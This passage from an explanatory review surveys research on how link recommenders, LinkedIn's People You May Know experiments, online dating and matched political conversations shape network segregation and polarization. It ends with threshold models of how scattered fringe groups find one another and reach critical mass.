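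Abebe and colleagues also studied a growing network in which each newcomer first picks some people from their own group and some from others, and then picks friends of those people. If newcomers choose 8 people from their own group, 2 from the other and no one else, 20% of ties cross between groups in the long run. If each then adds 10 friends of friends, 8 of them reached through friends from their own group, the share rises to 29%. Mixing also increases when friend-of-friend ties replace some of the first choices, so the effect doesn't depend on newcomers having more ties. A university that assigns rooms, or a platform that greets new users, could shift those first choices towards other groups. Later newcomers would then amplify the change for a while by meeting friends of friends, but it fades as the network grows unless someone keeps shifting the first choices.

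The researchers tested this model by fitting it to citations among more than 1.5 million papers from 2015 to 2020, treating a paper's field of study as its group. Mixing between fields approached the predicted level in five of six clusters of fields, all except artificial intelligence. They attributed 3–5% of the mixing to triadic closure. That percentage is an estimate from the model, because citation data don't show which references an author found through another paper's bibliography. Citing a paper is also a much smaller commitment than befriending someone from another party.

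An earlier model by Asikainen and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion, that triadic closure amplifies homophily. Abebe and colleagues traced the disagreement to one assumption in the earlier model, that people favour their own group as much when choosing among friends of friends as when choosing among strangers. When they removed that preference from friend-of-friend choices but kept it for strangers, triadic closure reduced segregation again. So the dispute is partly about how people respond to the suggestions they get, which researchers can measure.

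Zhao and colleagues cite an audit of Twitter in which accounts that followed Who to Follow suggestions ended up in denser but less politically uniform networks than accounts that found people through social endorsement. If that holds generally, Twitter's recommender raised clustering but produced less segregation than social endorsement did. One audit of one platform can't show whether it does, and the result would depend on how Twitter's software weighed its signals at the time.

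### What happens to minorities

Visibility also matters to a small group. Ferrara and colleagues measured it, alongside segregation, as the minority's share of the most important tenth of accounts, where an account is important if other important accounts follow it. They varied how strongly each group favoured its own members, and in most runs the minority made up 30% of accounts.

When both groups favoured their own members strongly and equally, three methods (Twitter's, the friend-of-friend count and a related random-walk method) directed new follows from both groups towards the majority. When a minority account follows a majority account, the new tie increases integration by the usual measure, but the minority lost places among the most important accounts. When the minority favoured its own members more strongly than the majority did, the same methods added ties within the minority and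 could increase its visibility. The minority did worst under these methods when each group mainly followed the other.

Abebe and colleagues, by contrast, proved that closing a random wedge (linking two people who share a contact) improves a minority's average position in a homophilous network. Their networks have no celebrities, whereas in those of Ferrara and colleagues a few accounts have a great many followers, and every user takes the top suggestion. These differences probably explain why the results differ, since four of the five methods Ferrara and colleagues tested widened the gap in follower counts. The fifth, Node2Vec, narrowed it and had smaller and more even effects on visibility. There are no comparable findings yet from a live platform, and Ferrara and colleagues name the lack of real networks as a limitation.

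### From separate groups to separate opinions

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models polarization in a network where software suggests ties between people with many shared contacts, whatever their opinions, and people influence those they have ties with. Earlier models explained polarization by letting people seek out others who agree with them, which nobody does in this model.

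Polarization still develops as the software keeps connecting people who already share contacts and older ties drop away. The network forms tight-knit communities with few ties between them, and opinions converge within each one. With little outside influence, two communities that happen to start on different sides of an issue can stay there and become more entrenched. The abstract uses the term "inadvertent echo chambers" for the result. Suggesting people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate, even though some people in the model react to contact with the other side by moving further away. In an article for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, the three researchers conclude that small changes to recommendations could have large effects on polarization.

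Dantas Franco and colleagues, a group that includes Santos, extended the model so that the software can also take opinions into account. The chance that user *i* receives a suggestion to connect with *j* is

*ρ* × *H*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *ρ*) × *S*ᵢⱼ

*S*ᵢⱼ measures structural similarity as the number of contacts that *i* and *j* share, raised to the power *η*. *H*ᵢⱼ measures opinion similarity as the distance between their opinions, raised to the power −*β*, so a smaller distance gives a larger value. The software divides each by its total over all candidates so that the chances add up to 1, and adds a little noise so that no candidate is ruled out. The weight *ρ* runs from 0 (shared contacts only, as in the 2021 model) to 1 (opinions only).

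For instance, a user might have only two candidates, Pia and Sam. Pia shares 4 contacts with the user and differs from them by 2 in opinion. Sam shares 2 contacts and differs by 1. With both exponents at 1 and no noise, Pia's chance is 67% based on shared contacts alone and 33% based on opinions alone. If *ρ* is 0.75, her overall chance is 42% and Sam's is 58%.

In each round, every user accepts one suggestion and drops an old tie at random. Then all users update their opinions at the same time. Each keeps 99% of their current opinion and adds the average pull of their contacts, who each pull towards their own side. Extreme contacts have limited influence, so one with an opinion of 10 pulls only about 1.4 times as hard as one with an opinion of 3. Without contacts, an opinion slowly fades to neutral, as it would for a passing controversy. With these settings, everyone in a connected network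 ends up with the same opinion if ties stay fixed or change at random, so any lasting polarization comes from the recommendations.

Both kinds of similarity polarized the population once they were strong enough. When opinions counted for more, polarization came suddenly, at exponents of about 1, and split the network into two groups of similar size with no ties between them. When shared contacts counted for more, polarization required exponents above 1, and the network broke into a large majority and many small opposing communities. Abebe's random wedge corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, where suggestions based mainly on shared contacts caused no polarization in this model. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, although group membership is fixed in Abebe's model and users' opinions change in Dantas Franco's.

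Combining the two kinds of similarity gave the most encouraging result. With strong opinion similarity (*β* = 4), a weak preference for shared contacts (*η* below 1) and *ρ* between about 0.5 and 0.75, two camps remained, but they kept some ties with each other and held more moderate opinions. With higher *ρ*, the camps separated and became more extreme. With *ρ* below 0.5, everyone ended up on one side.

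That last outcome, consensus, counts as zero polarization even though everyone in the model holds the same strong opinion, near one end of the scale. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also report "radicalization", the average distance of opinions from neutral. A platform that tracked only polarization could mistake this kind of consensus for success.

Suggesting people with shared contacts can also either reduce fragmentation or cause it, depending on small differences in the rules. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, simulated 100 people, each with one of two opinions. People either copied a neighbour's opinion or moved one of their ties to someone who agreed with them. If they could choose anyone who agreed, frequent moves split the network into two large halves. If they could choose only friends of friends who agreed, it broke into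 many small groups and isolated individuals. In networks that began with high clustering, the typical fragment held only about 8% of the population. The rule used by Dantas Franco and colleagues suggests people who either share contacts or agree, so each criterion can reach people the other misses. Veider and colleagues required both, so a group that lost its last outside tie had no friends of friends outside the group through whom to reconnect.

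Whether users sort into like-minded circles before or after their opinions split depends on how the software chooses posts. Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 accounts whose users ignore opinions too far from their own and sometimes replace a contact they disagree with. When the software chose posts by opinion, users typically sorted into like-minded circles first, and the eventual split in opinion was deeper. When it chose posts by people with many shared contacts, opinions more often split first and the network separated afterwards. In the usual argument against link recommenders, the network separates first.

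A recommender's effect on polarization also depends on the starting network. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021), Cinus, Minici and colleagues report that recommenders raised polarization in simulated networks that were not yet divided into communities, but had little effect, or occasionally a negative one, in networks that were already segregated. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (2021), Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet simulated several common recommenders on real Twitter networks, using a model to estimate changes in opinion. Some recommenders increased polarization and others reduced it.

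All of these models need a rule for how people influence one another. Mäs and Bischofberger, cited in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on that rule. If people average the views around them, separate groups can settle on different views, but neither becomes more extreme than its members already were. In the 2013 model from *Differentiation without Distancing*, people exchange arguments instead. Those who lean the same way give each other new reasons to lean further, so groups move apart even though nobody dislikes the other side.

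Few studies measure this last step, and most of them concern what people see rather than whom they know. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on YouTube in which recommendations that reinforced viewers' leanings had limited effects over a short period. Slower effects remain possible, and watching recommended videos differs from making a friend. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of studies on recommender systems, finds direct evidence that these systems affect what people see, less consistent evidence of feedback loops, and the weakest evidence for changes in attitudes. Experiments on conversations between political opponents come closer to testing how a new tie affects someone's opinions.

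### What people choose for themselves

People sort themselves without software, and how strongly they do so affects every estimate above. The strength of this sorting is hard to measure from existing networks, because people who share a party often also share a neighbourhood, a religion or a taste in television. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by creating eight bot accounts that looked human and had identical descriptions, except for which American party they supported and how strongly. They randomly assigned 842 politically active Twitter users to the bots, had the bots follow them, and counted how many followed back.

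Twitter users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party. The gap was about 9 percentage points, which implies that roughly 14 in 100 users followed back a bot from their own party and 5 in 100 a bot from the other. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference, and the strength of the bot's partisanship made no clear difference. The measured effect is large compared with the 35% increase from a visible mutual contact in the later experiment with bots on X. The researchers planned to follow 6,000 users, but Twitter blocked the bots after two days. They selected people who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, who probably care more about party than most users do. The bots also declared their politics openly, unlike many of the people in a list of suggestions.

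Such a preference can reverse the effect of a recommender. In the example with two groups of 500, 30% of suggestions made in proportion to shared contacts crossed between groups, enough to mix them. If users accept suggestions from their own group three times as readily, only about 12% of new ties will cross, compared with 17% of existing ties, so the groups become more separate. Random suggestions would still mix them, with about 27% of new ties crossing. The preference also supports Asikainen's assumption of biased choice in politics, at least where party labels are visible. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* presents evidence that blocking people from the other party also contributes to political sorting there, and a link recommender has little influence over blocking.

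Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether a social network would divide even with hardly any software. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with a profile drawn from an American election survey. At each step, a user could write a post, repost one or follow someone. The platform did not suggest people to follow. After 10,000 steps, the network had divided along party lines in all five runs.

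The E–I index measures the division by subtracting the number of ties within groups from the number between groups and dividing by the total. A score of −1 means no ties cross between groups. The average was −0.84, so about 8% of follows connected accounts from different parties. Runs ranged from −0.74 to −0.89, and two other language models produced the same pattern.

The paper overstates this result by describing it as one without recommendation algorithms. Half of each user's feed was popular posts by people the user didn't follow but could choose to follow. That is a simple form of post ranking, though not a link recommender. When those posts appeared in chronological order instead, popular accounts gained fewer followers but the network stayed just as divided, so ranking by popularity doesn't explain the division. Hiding users' biographies when others decided whether to follow them also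 made little difference.

A more serious doubt is whether the simulated people behave like real ones. Language models learn from text that often caricatures partisans, so simulated partisans may follow their own side more faithfully than real voters do. Veider and colleagues consider such models poorly suited to isolating the causes of opinion change, because they carry hidden biases and don't reliably reproduce human decisions. However, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) ran 13,835 simulated users and found that adding verified news to their feeds changed engagement in the same direction as in a comparable study of real people. That comparison concerned news, and it doesn't show that simulated users choose whom to follow as people do. The simulation by Larooij and Törnberg shows that a divided network can arise without a link recommender,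 but not how much of the division on Twitter or Facebook arose that way.

They also tried to reduce the division by changing the feed. Showing users more posts from the other party had almost no effect, because users kept reposting and following their own side. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning worked best, raising the share of follows between parties from about 8% to 13%.

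## Weak ties and matches between strangers

People hear about jobs, flats and possible partners through those they know, so when a network is divided, its groups hear about different opportunities. Experiments on millions of LinkedIn members have tested Granovetter's claim that weak ties carry such news from one circle to another. Other researchers have studied what happens when someone arranges for strangers to meet.

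### Why bridges are weak ties

Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. If someone spends a lot of time with each of two friends, the friends will probably meet, and because close friends tend to be alike, they will probably get on. He therefore assumed, as a deliberate exaggeration, that two people with strong ties to the same person always know each other at least slightly.

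If any two close friends of the same person know each other, strong ties hardly ever connect separate circles. A bridge is a tie that provides the only route between two people. Maya's tie with her old colleague Omar, her circle's only contact in another city, is a bridge. If Maya were close to both Omar and Ana, however, Ana and Omar would know each other. News could then also travel from Maya to Omar through Ana, so Maya's tie with Omar would not be a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is rare. Weak ties have no such restriction, though many aren't bridges. A former classmate who still sees all of Maya's other classmates probably tells her little that she hasn't already heard.

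True bridges are rare in large networks because there is nearly always another route between two people. Granovetter therefore also defined a local bridge, a tie between two people who would otherwise be at least three steps apart. If Maya and Omar lost touch and the shortest remaining chain between them had five steps, news could still travel along it, but would probably stop partway.

Some of his evidence came from other people's studies. In one, 851 pupils at a Michigan school listed their eight best friends in order. Starting from small random groups of pupils, the researchers followed the lists from friend to friend. They reached the fewest pupils through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth choices. In another study, white volunteers tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger by passing it along a chain of people they knew. The booklet reached the stranger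 in 50% of chains when the first white person to hand it to a Black person called the recipient an acquaintance, compared with 26% when they called the recipient a friend.

The best-known evidence is Granovetter's survey of professionals and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found their new job through a contact, 9 had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 30 less often but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. Watts remarks in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that Granovetter's paper is almost entirely qualitative, with only a handful of statistics.

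The survey also has a problem, which Granovetter acknowledged in a footnote. Most people have many more weak ties than strong ones, so most job news might come through weak ties even if each is less useful than a strong one. Suppose Ben has 20 close friends and 300 acquaintances, and each friend is five times as likely as each acquaintance to tell him about a job. About three-quarters of his job news will still come from acquaintances, but another close friend would help him more than another acquaintance.

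Later studies of very large networks, including Facebook, seemed to confirm that stronger ties were more useful for finding jobs. MIT News reports that some scholars called this the "paradox of weak ties". But those studies compared ties that people had formed for themselves. Close friends often work in the same trade and have similar abilities, so someone who joined a friend's company might have ended up there without the friend's help.

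### LinkedIn's experiments

Wang and Uzzi (2022), in a commentary in *Science*, wrote that nobody had tested the theory of weak ties causally until that year, when a team from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT published a test in the same issue. The team analysed experiments from 2015 and 2019 in which LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of its People You May Know software. The software combined three predictions: whether a member would send an invitation, whether the other person would accept, and how much the two would then interact. Each version combined these differently, and because the number of mutual contacts was one of the most important signals, some members formed more strong ties and others more weak ones.

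More than 4 million people took part in 2015 and formed 19 million new ties. More than 16 million took part in 2019. They formed about 2 billion ties, applied for over 70 million jobs and started 600,000 new jobs.

The team measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages the two people exchanged. The other was the overlap between their contacts:

*M* / (*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ − *M* − 2)

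*M* is the number of mutual contacts, and *D*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ are the two people's total numbers of contacts. The denominator counts everyone else who knows at least one of them, so the formula expresses Granovetter's idea of overlap. If Maya has 100 contacts, Omar has 80 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/168, or about 6%.

LinkedIn doesn't record who told whom about a job. The team counted a job move through a tie if Ben joined a company at least a year after Carl did, and the two had been connected for at least a year when Ben joined. Some of these moves will be coincidences, but those are probably more common among people in the same circle, so they would tend to make strong ties look more useful than they are.

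Members still decided which suggestions to accept, and ambitious people may accept different ones, so the team compared everyone who got one version with everyone who got another, a method called instrumental variables. Suppose one version leads its members to form 200 more weak ties than another version does, with no difference in strong ties, and 2 more of its members then change jobs. The estimate would be one extra job move per 100 extra weak ties. Ambition doesn't distort this estimate because members got their versions at random. The method works only if the versions affected job moves solely through the new ties. The team reported that the experiments didn't change LinkedIn's job recommendations or job search, and that members' posting and messaging hardly changed.

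Simple correlations in the LinkedIn data reproduced the paradox, with stronger ties going together with more job moves, but the experimental estimates did not. The chance that a new tie led to a job move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by messages, the least active ties raised the chance of a job move most and the most active ties raised it least, with little difference in between. The estimated chance of a job move through any single tie was only a fraction of 1%.

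The inverted U comes from the smaller 2015 experiment, and 98.8% of that data is from the United States. The 2019 experiment accounts for most of the 20 million people and all of the 600,000 jobs, but it was too recent to track job moves, which take time, so the team used it to study applications. In that data, weak ties led to more applications than strong ties did, especially in industries that use a lot of software or suit remote work, but strong ties led to more in industries that use less software and fewer robots. The members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than other members and more active in looking for work, and LinkedIn has relatively few shop and warehouse workers.

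American LinkedIn members had several hundred contacts on average, so ten mutual contacts is a small overlap. Software that always suggests the person with the most mutual contacts will therefore often suggest someone with more than the most useful number. But a person with no mutual contacts is also less useful than one with a few. The team did not test why. Perhaps news from a separate circle is rarely relevant (a dentist gains little from hearing about vacancies in shipping), or people don't vouch for someone nobody they know has met.

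### Scientists who met for 90 minutes

Link recommenders mostly suggest people who already share contacts, but an organiser can put strangers in a room. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested this at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. The school and its 17 affiliated hospitals and institutes employ 11,000 faculty, according to a World Bank blog post, so most of them can't know each other. As part of a research grant competition, the researchers randomly assigned scientists to 90-minute sessions to share information about their work, then looked at which pairs applied for a grant together.

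Attending the same session raised the chance that two scientists would apply together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%, or 12 extra joint applications for every 10,000 pairs. A session of 30 people would contain 435 pairs, so two such sessions would produce about one extra joint application. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of this kind, puts the effect at about a third of that of working in the same hospital or clinical area. Any effect is notable, since the scientists already shared an employer and could look each other up online.

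Because people were assigned to sessions at random, the extra joint applications are added ties in the strict sense, at least over the period of the competition. But the figures cover only applications, so they don't show whether the new pairs did better research than the old ones.

The effect was larger for pairs in the same specialization. Any kind of introduction can sort people, matching like with like, or mix them, matching people across a difference. The sessions mixed scientists at random, and the scientists then did some sorting themselves by choosing partners who worked on similar things.

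### Couples who met as strangers

Online dating introduces strangers on a far larger scale. Americans used to meet their partners mainly through friends, or in places such as bars, workplaces and churches. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Rosenfeld and colleagues that meeting online had been the most common way for couples to meet since 2013. People who meet through friends tend to share a social circle, and so often a race, religion and level of education. Online dating could make marriages more mixed, because people who meet that way usually have no contacts in common.

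*The Strength of Absent Ties* (Hergovich and Ortega, 2017) models how online dating changes who marries whom. The model has several races of equal size and assumes homophily by race, so the chance *q* that two people of different races know each other is lower than the chance for two people of the same race. Each person's personality is a point on a square, and everyone wants to marry the person of the opposite sex whose point is nearest. In each round, everyone points at their favourite among the people they can reach. Any two who point at each other marry and leave, and the rest point again. The model represents online dating as a rise in *q*.

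The effect depends on whether people can marry friends of friends. Suppose there are two races of 50 people, everyone knows all the members of their own race, and any two people of different races have a 1/50 chance of knowing each other, so each person knows on average one member of the other race. If people can marry only someone they know, about 2% of marriages will be interracial. If they can also marry a friend of a friend, the share rises to about 46%, close to the 50% that would result if race played no part. A woman and a man of different races will know each other or share a friend unless she knows nobody of his race and he knows nobody of hers. Each of these has a probability of about 37%, so both are true only about 14% of the time.

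Hergovich and Ortega argue that a mixed couple later introduces friends from both sides, not that someone who goes on a date can then date all of that person's friends. They therefore expect the true effect to lie between the two cases, which in this example means anywhere from 2% to 46%. The main version of their model assumes that nobody cares about race, though they report that adding racial preferences doesn't change the general result. New ties in the model join people of different races at random, so the model doesn't show what happens on a dating site that sorts its users.

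Even in Hergovich and Ortega's model, more ties between races do not always mean more interracial marriages. One small example starts with two marriages, both interracial. A new acquaintance across races then lets a man marry a woman he likes better, and his former match marries a man of her own race. There are now three marriages, only one of them interracial. Their simulations suggest that such cases are rare.

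A test of the model compared American states between 2000 and 2016, using the spread of home broadband as a stand-in for online dating. One more broadband line per 100 people was associated with a rise of about 0.05 percentage points, three years later, in the chance that a married person's spouse was of another race. Broadband is a crude stand-in because it also changed how people worked, moved house and kept in touch. The data also covered all married people, including many who had married long before.

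### Why studies of mixed couples disagree

Surveys that ask couples how they met give more direct evidence. *Online Exogamy Reconsidered* (Thomas, 2019) used two national surveys, from 2009 and 2017, with 3,036 American couples who had met since 1996. The share who met online rose from 4.4% of couples formed in the late 1990s to 38.9% of those formed between 2015 and mid-2017. Unlike earlier studies, Thomas controlled for the diversity of each person's neighbourhood and city, because people in mixed cities might also use the internet more to find partners.

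| Compared with couples who met offline, couples who met online were... | Difference |
|---|---|
| of different races or ethnicities | 6 percentage points more often |
| of different religions | 12.5 percentage points more often |
| a graduate and a non-graduate | 7.5 percentage points more often |
| closer in age | by more than half a year |
| supporters of different parties | no clear difference |

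Couples who were introduced online by friends, or who already knew each other and reconnected there, were no more mixed than couples who had met offline. Thomas takes this as a sign that meeting online leads to more mixed couples because it connects strangers. He estimates that without the internet, the interracial share of couples formed each year in the 2010s would have been about 1.8 percentage points lower. Interracial couples would still have become more common, but more slowly.

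A Pew Research Center survey found that 30% of people who had met their partner online had a partner of another race or ethnicity, compared with 19% of those who had met offline. But the gap disappeared among people under 40. Younger Americans probably meet partners of other races more often however they meet, and they also meet online more, so the overall gap partly reflects age. Thomas included only couples from the internet era and controlled for the year they met, and he still found a difference. Neither survey can rule out that people who are open to a partner of another race or religion are also more willing to look online.

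The two studies also treat online dating as one thing. Hwang and colleagues examined eleven dating platforms separately, using the records of 766,074 Americans who married between 2008 and 2018. They measured each platform's popularity by state and year from how often people searched for its name on Google. Where Tinder's popularity was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), the share of same-race marriages was 0.9 percentage points lower, nearly a third of the 3-point fall over the whole period. But where Match.com and Zoosk were more popular, the share was about half a percentage point higher. Only Coffee Meets Bagel clearly affected the share of couples with the same level of education, lowering it slightly.

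Tinder has no race filter, so its users can't exclude people of other races before seeing their profiles. Match.com and Zoosk have one, though Match.com charges for it. This fits the results, but eHarmony also sells a race filter and was associated with slightly fewer same-race marriages. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat filters as a partial explanation, since platforms also attract different people. The evidence is also limited because they checked for filters in 2022, four years after their marriage data ended, and because the Tinder estimate is only marginally significant once the other ten platforms are included.

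A survey of 1,986 Black and white Americans compared each person's relationships that began online with those that began offline, so fixed differences between people can't explain the results. In densely populated areas, meeting online went with fewer same-race partners, except among people who strongly preferred their own race. In thinly populated areas, people with that preference were more likely to have a same-race partner when they met online, but only if they used a race filter. Presumably people in big cities can meet enough people of their own race without software, while people in small towns rely on the filter to find them.

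Results also differ between countries. *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada* reviews earlier research in which couples who met online more often had different education levels in Australia, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US, but less often in South Korea. The Korean result comes from a single dating site, and Hwang and colleagues note that the same site made couples less alike in occupation. A national survey averages over sites with different rules and users, so it can find more mixing even while some of those sites increase sorting.

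### Pairing political opponents

Thomas found that meeting online did not make couples more likely to cross party lines. A German newspaper project, started by ZEIT ONLINE, set out to bring political opponents together. In autumn 2018, thousands of people across the country met a stranger for a private conversation about politics, according to IZA's *Deutschland spricht*. People registered by answering questions on contested political issues, and software paired them with someone nearby who had given opposing answers. Each received an email introducing the other, and under the rule of double consent, they got in touch only if both accepted.

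*How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization* (Fang, Heuser and Stötzer, 2023) looks at people who accepted their match before their partner had. It compares those whose partner then accepted with those whose partner did not. The partner's decision served as a kind of lottery among people who were equally willing to meet. Partners might have been more likely to accept people who sounded pleasant in the email, so the researchers adjusted for what the email revealed. About 13% of the pairs in which both people accepted never met, but the researchers counted them as if they had, to avoid a new selection problem.

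The software could choose only from people within 20 km, so many participants got a partner who mostly agreed with them. This made the comparison possible for like-minded pairs too. The researchers had 775 first accepters with a like-minded partner and 748 with an opposed one. They surveyed everyone five days before the official date and again a week after it.

Talking to a like-minded partner made people's views more extreme by about 15% of a standard deviation, whether or not they enjoyed the conversation. If extremity follows a bell curve, that moves a person of average extremity to about the 56th percentile. Talking to someone from the other side did not make views more moderate or more extreme, but it reduced hostility to that side by about 27% of a standard deviation. It also raised people's trust in others, and their belief that people care about one another, by about 20% of a standard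 deviation. These pairs did not avoid difficult subjects and were more likely to discuss a topic if they disagreed about it.

Neither result fits a model in which people average their opinions with those of their contacts. Fang and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings to the experience of meeting someone rather than to the arguments, because unusually good meetings went with much larger changes and bad ones could cancel or reverse the warming.

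The participants had volunteered to talk politics with a stranger, which most people never do, and one week is a short time. But a separate team studied the 2021 round, which took place online because of the pandemic, and also found that conversations with opponents reduced hostility without changing views. American experiments are less consistent. In one, hostility fell only when researchers told the pairs to talk about something other than politics, while another found improvements from political conversations too. The German survey measured how one conversation affected people's attitudes but not whether the pairs stayed in touch, so it can't show how a lasting tie between opponents would affect them.

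### Sorting, mixing and the matching rule

Nearly every match sorts people by some traits and mixes them by others, and the matching rule determines which. The German project paired people who held different opinions but lived near each other, and it admitted only people willing to have the conversation. In Thomas's data, couples who met on dating sites were more likely than other couples to differ in religion, but they were closer in age, probably because most sites make age a main search criterion.

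The rule's results depend on people's own preferences, and requiring both people to agree magnifies the effect of those preferences. Suppose two groups are the same size, and people agree to meet someone from their own group 30% of the time and someone from the other group 10% of the time. (In the Twitter experiment with partisan bots, users favoured their own party by about the same ratio.) If only one person has to agree, as with a follow, random suggestions produce 25% of ties across the groups. If both must agree and they decide independently, pairs from the same group match 9% of the time (30% × 30%) and pairs from different groups 1% of the time (10% × 10%), so only 10% of ties are across the groups. The table shows the results of different rules for 200 suggestions.

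| Whom the software suggests | Matches | Matches across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 10 | 1 |
| Whoever is likeliest to agree | 18 | 0 |
| Only people from the other group | 2 | 2 |
| Only people from the other group, where both are open to it | 18 | 18 |

A service that tries to maximise matches will drift towards the second row, even if nobody intends to divide people. The third row mixes the groups, but almost none of its suggestions lead to matches. The last row assumes that the 10% average combines a third of each group, who say yes 30% of the time to people from either group, with the rest, who never say yes to the other group. Software that can tell these two kinds of people apart can sort people by openness while mixing the groups, and produce as many matches as the second row. Thomas suggests that online dating may already work a little like this, by helping open-minded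 people find each other. An introducing agent could ask people whether they are open to meeting someone from the other group.

In practice, people are open to varying degrees, and they may not know how open they are until they have met someone. A race filter also sorts people by willingness, but it lets one person's preference rule out everyone in a group, including those who would have made a good match.

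The traits to match people on depend on the purpose of the introduction. Two scientists need enough shared knowledge to write an application together, so pairing biochemists with surgeons at random would probably waste most of their time. A job seeker needs someone who hears different news, though the LinkedIn results suggest that a few mutual contacts still help. Reducing hostility between political camps requires introducing people who disagree, and pairing people who already agree risks making both more extreme. Two patients with the same rare disease are introduced because they share it, so their other differences hardly matter.

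## How scattered fringe groups gather

A fringe group is a set of people who share a rare aim or belief that most others reject, whether or not it is harmful. Neo-Nazis fit the definition, and so do members of a persecuted religious minority. Patients with a rare disease don't quite fit, because nobody rejects their wish for treatment, but they are just as scattered. In each case, people have to find one another, and then enough of them have to take part for the group to achieve anything.

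### Finding one another

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 shares some aim, and Ana, who is one of them, has 150 acquaintances. If her acquaintances are a random sample of the population, the chance that at least one shares her aim is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. A town of 50,000 has about five such people, and most will never knowingly meet another.

Suppose a website shows Ana 100 profiles, and five of them belong to people who share her aim. To find five by chance, she would have to get to know about 50,000 people.

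Being right 5% of the time is 500 times better than chance, and a fairly ordinary clue can achieve it. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million share Ana's aim. If half of them follow a certain page, and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else does, the page has about 50 followers with the aim and 1,000 without it, so about 5% of its followers share the aim. Software can suggest these followers to one another without any information about what they have in common.

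Friend-of-friend recommendation is less suited to finding people who share a rare aim. If Ana and each of her acquaintances have 150 acquaintances, up to 22,500 people are two steps away from her, and about two of them share her aim. Software that ranks people by mutual contacts is unlikely to put those two near the top. Suggesting people based on their behaviour, or suggesting groups, has a better chance of finding them.

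Real acquaintances are not a random sample. Homophily can raise Ana's chance, since some diseases run in families and members of a sect may meet at services, but secrecy lowers it. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, point out that most xenophobes probably don't advertise their views, which makes like-minded people especially hard to find offline. If only one in five people with Ana's aim tells their acquaintances about it, her chance of learning that she knows one falls to 0.3%. For a member of a persecuted minority, asking the wrong person may also be dangerous, but they can browse a group's page without asking anyone.

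A group also saves newcomers most of the search, because once 20 people have gathered, the next person only has to find the group.

### Critical mass

People who have found one another may still do nothing, because each is waiting for others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining in begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person may join a large riot but not a small one.

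His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 riots unprompted and breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, the person with threshold 2 now sees two rioters and follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody follows the first rioter, and a newspaper would report a lone troublemaker instead of a mob, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

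In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people taking part at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60% of a crowd is rioting, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will riot in the next round. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Introducing one new person can restart a group effort that has stalled. Suppose five people in one town have a stigmatised disease and want the hospital to open a clinic. Signing a public petition would reveal their illness, so most will sign only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so one person signs and the petition stalls. Then software introduces them to Zoe, a patient with a threshold of 1 from a town where nobody has signed anything. She signs, which brings the total to two,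 so the two people with a threshold of 2 sign, followed by the remaining two. All six have now signed, though nobody's views or threshold changed. The critical mass, the number of participants needed for a group's activity to keep drawing in others, was two. The same process could occur in a group planning an attack.

Gathering can also change the share of people a person sees taking part. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100. In the crowd, 48 people are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends there. If each friend counts as two strangers, the person perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An online group can have a similar effect. Someone with a threshold of 25% who sees 3 of 150 acquaintances taking part (2%) will stay out, but may join after a month in a group where 12 of 40 members do (30%).

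Very small differences in thresholds can change the outcome. In Granovetter's model of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, about 6 people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly all of them riot if it is just over. Chance also affects who ends up in a crowd. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, 37% of crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join them. About half of the crowds therefore end with no rioters or one. But if each crowd has a 10% chance of a large riot, ten crowds have a 65% chance of at least one. By the same reasoning, a platform that helps thousands of small groups to form will produce some whose mix of members leads them to act, even if the average member is no more radical than before.

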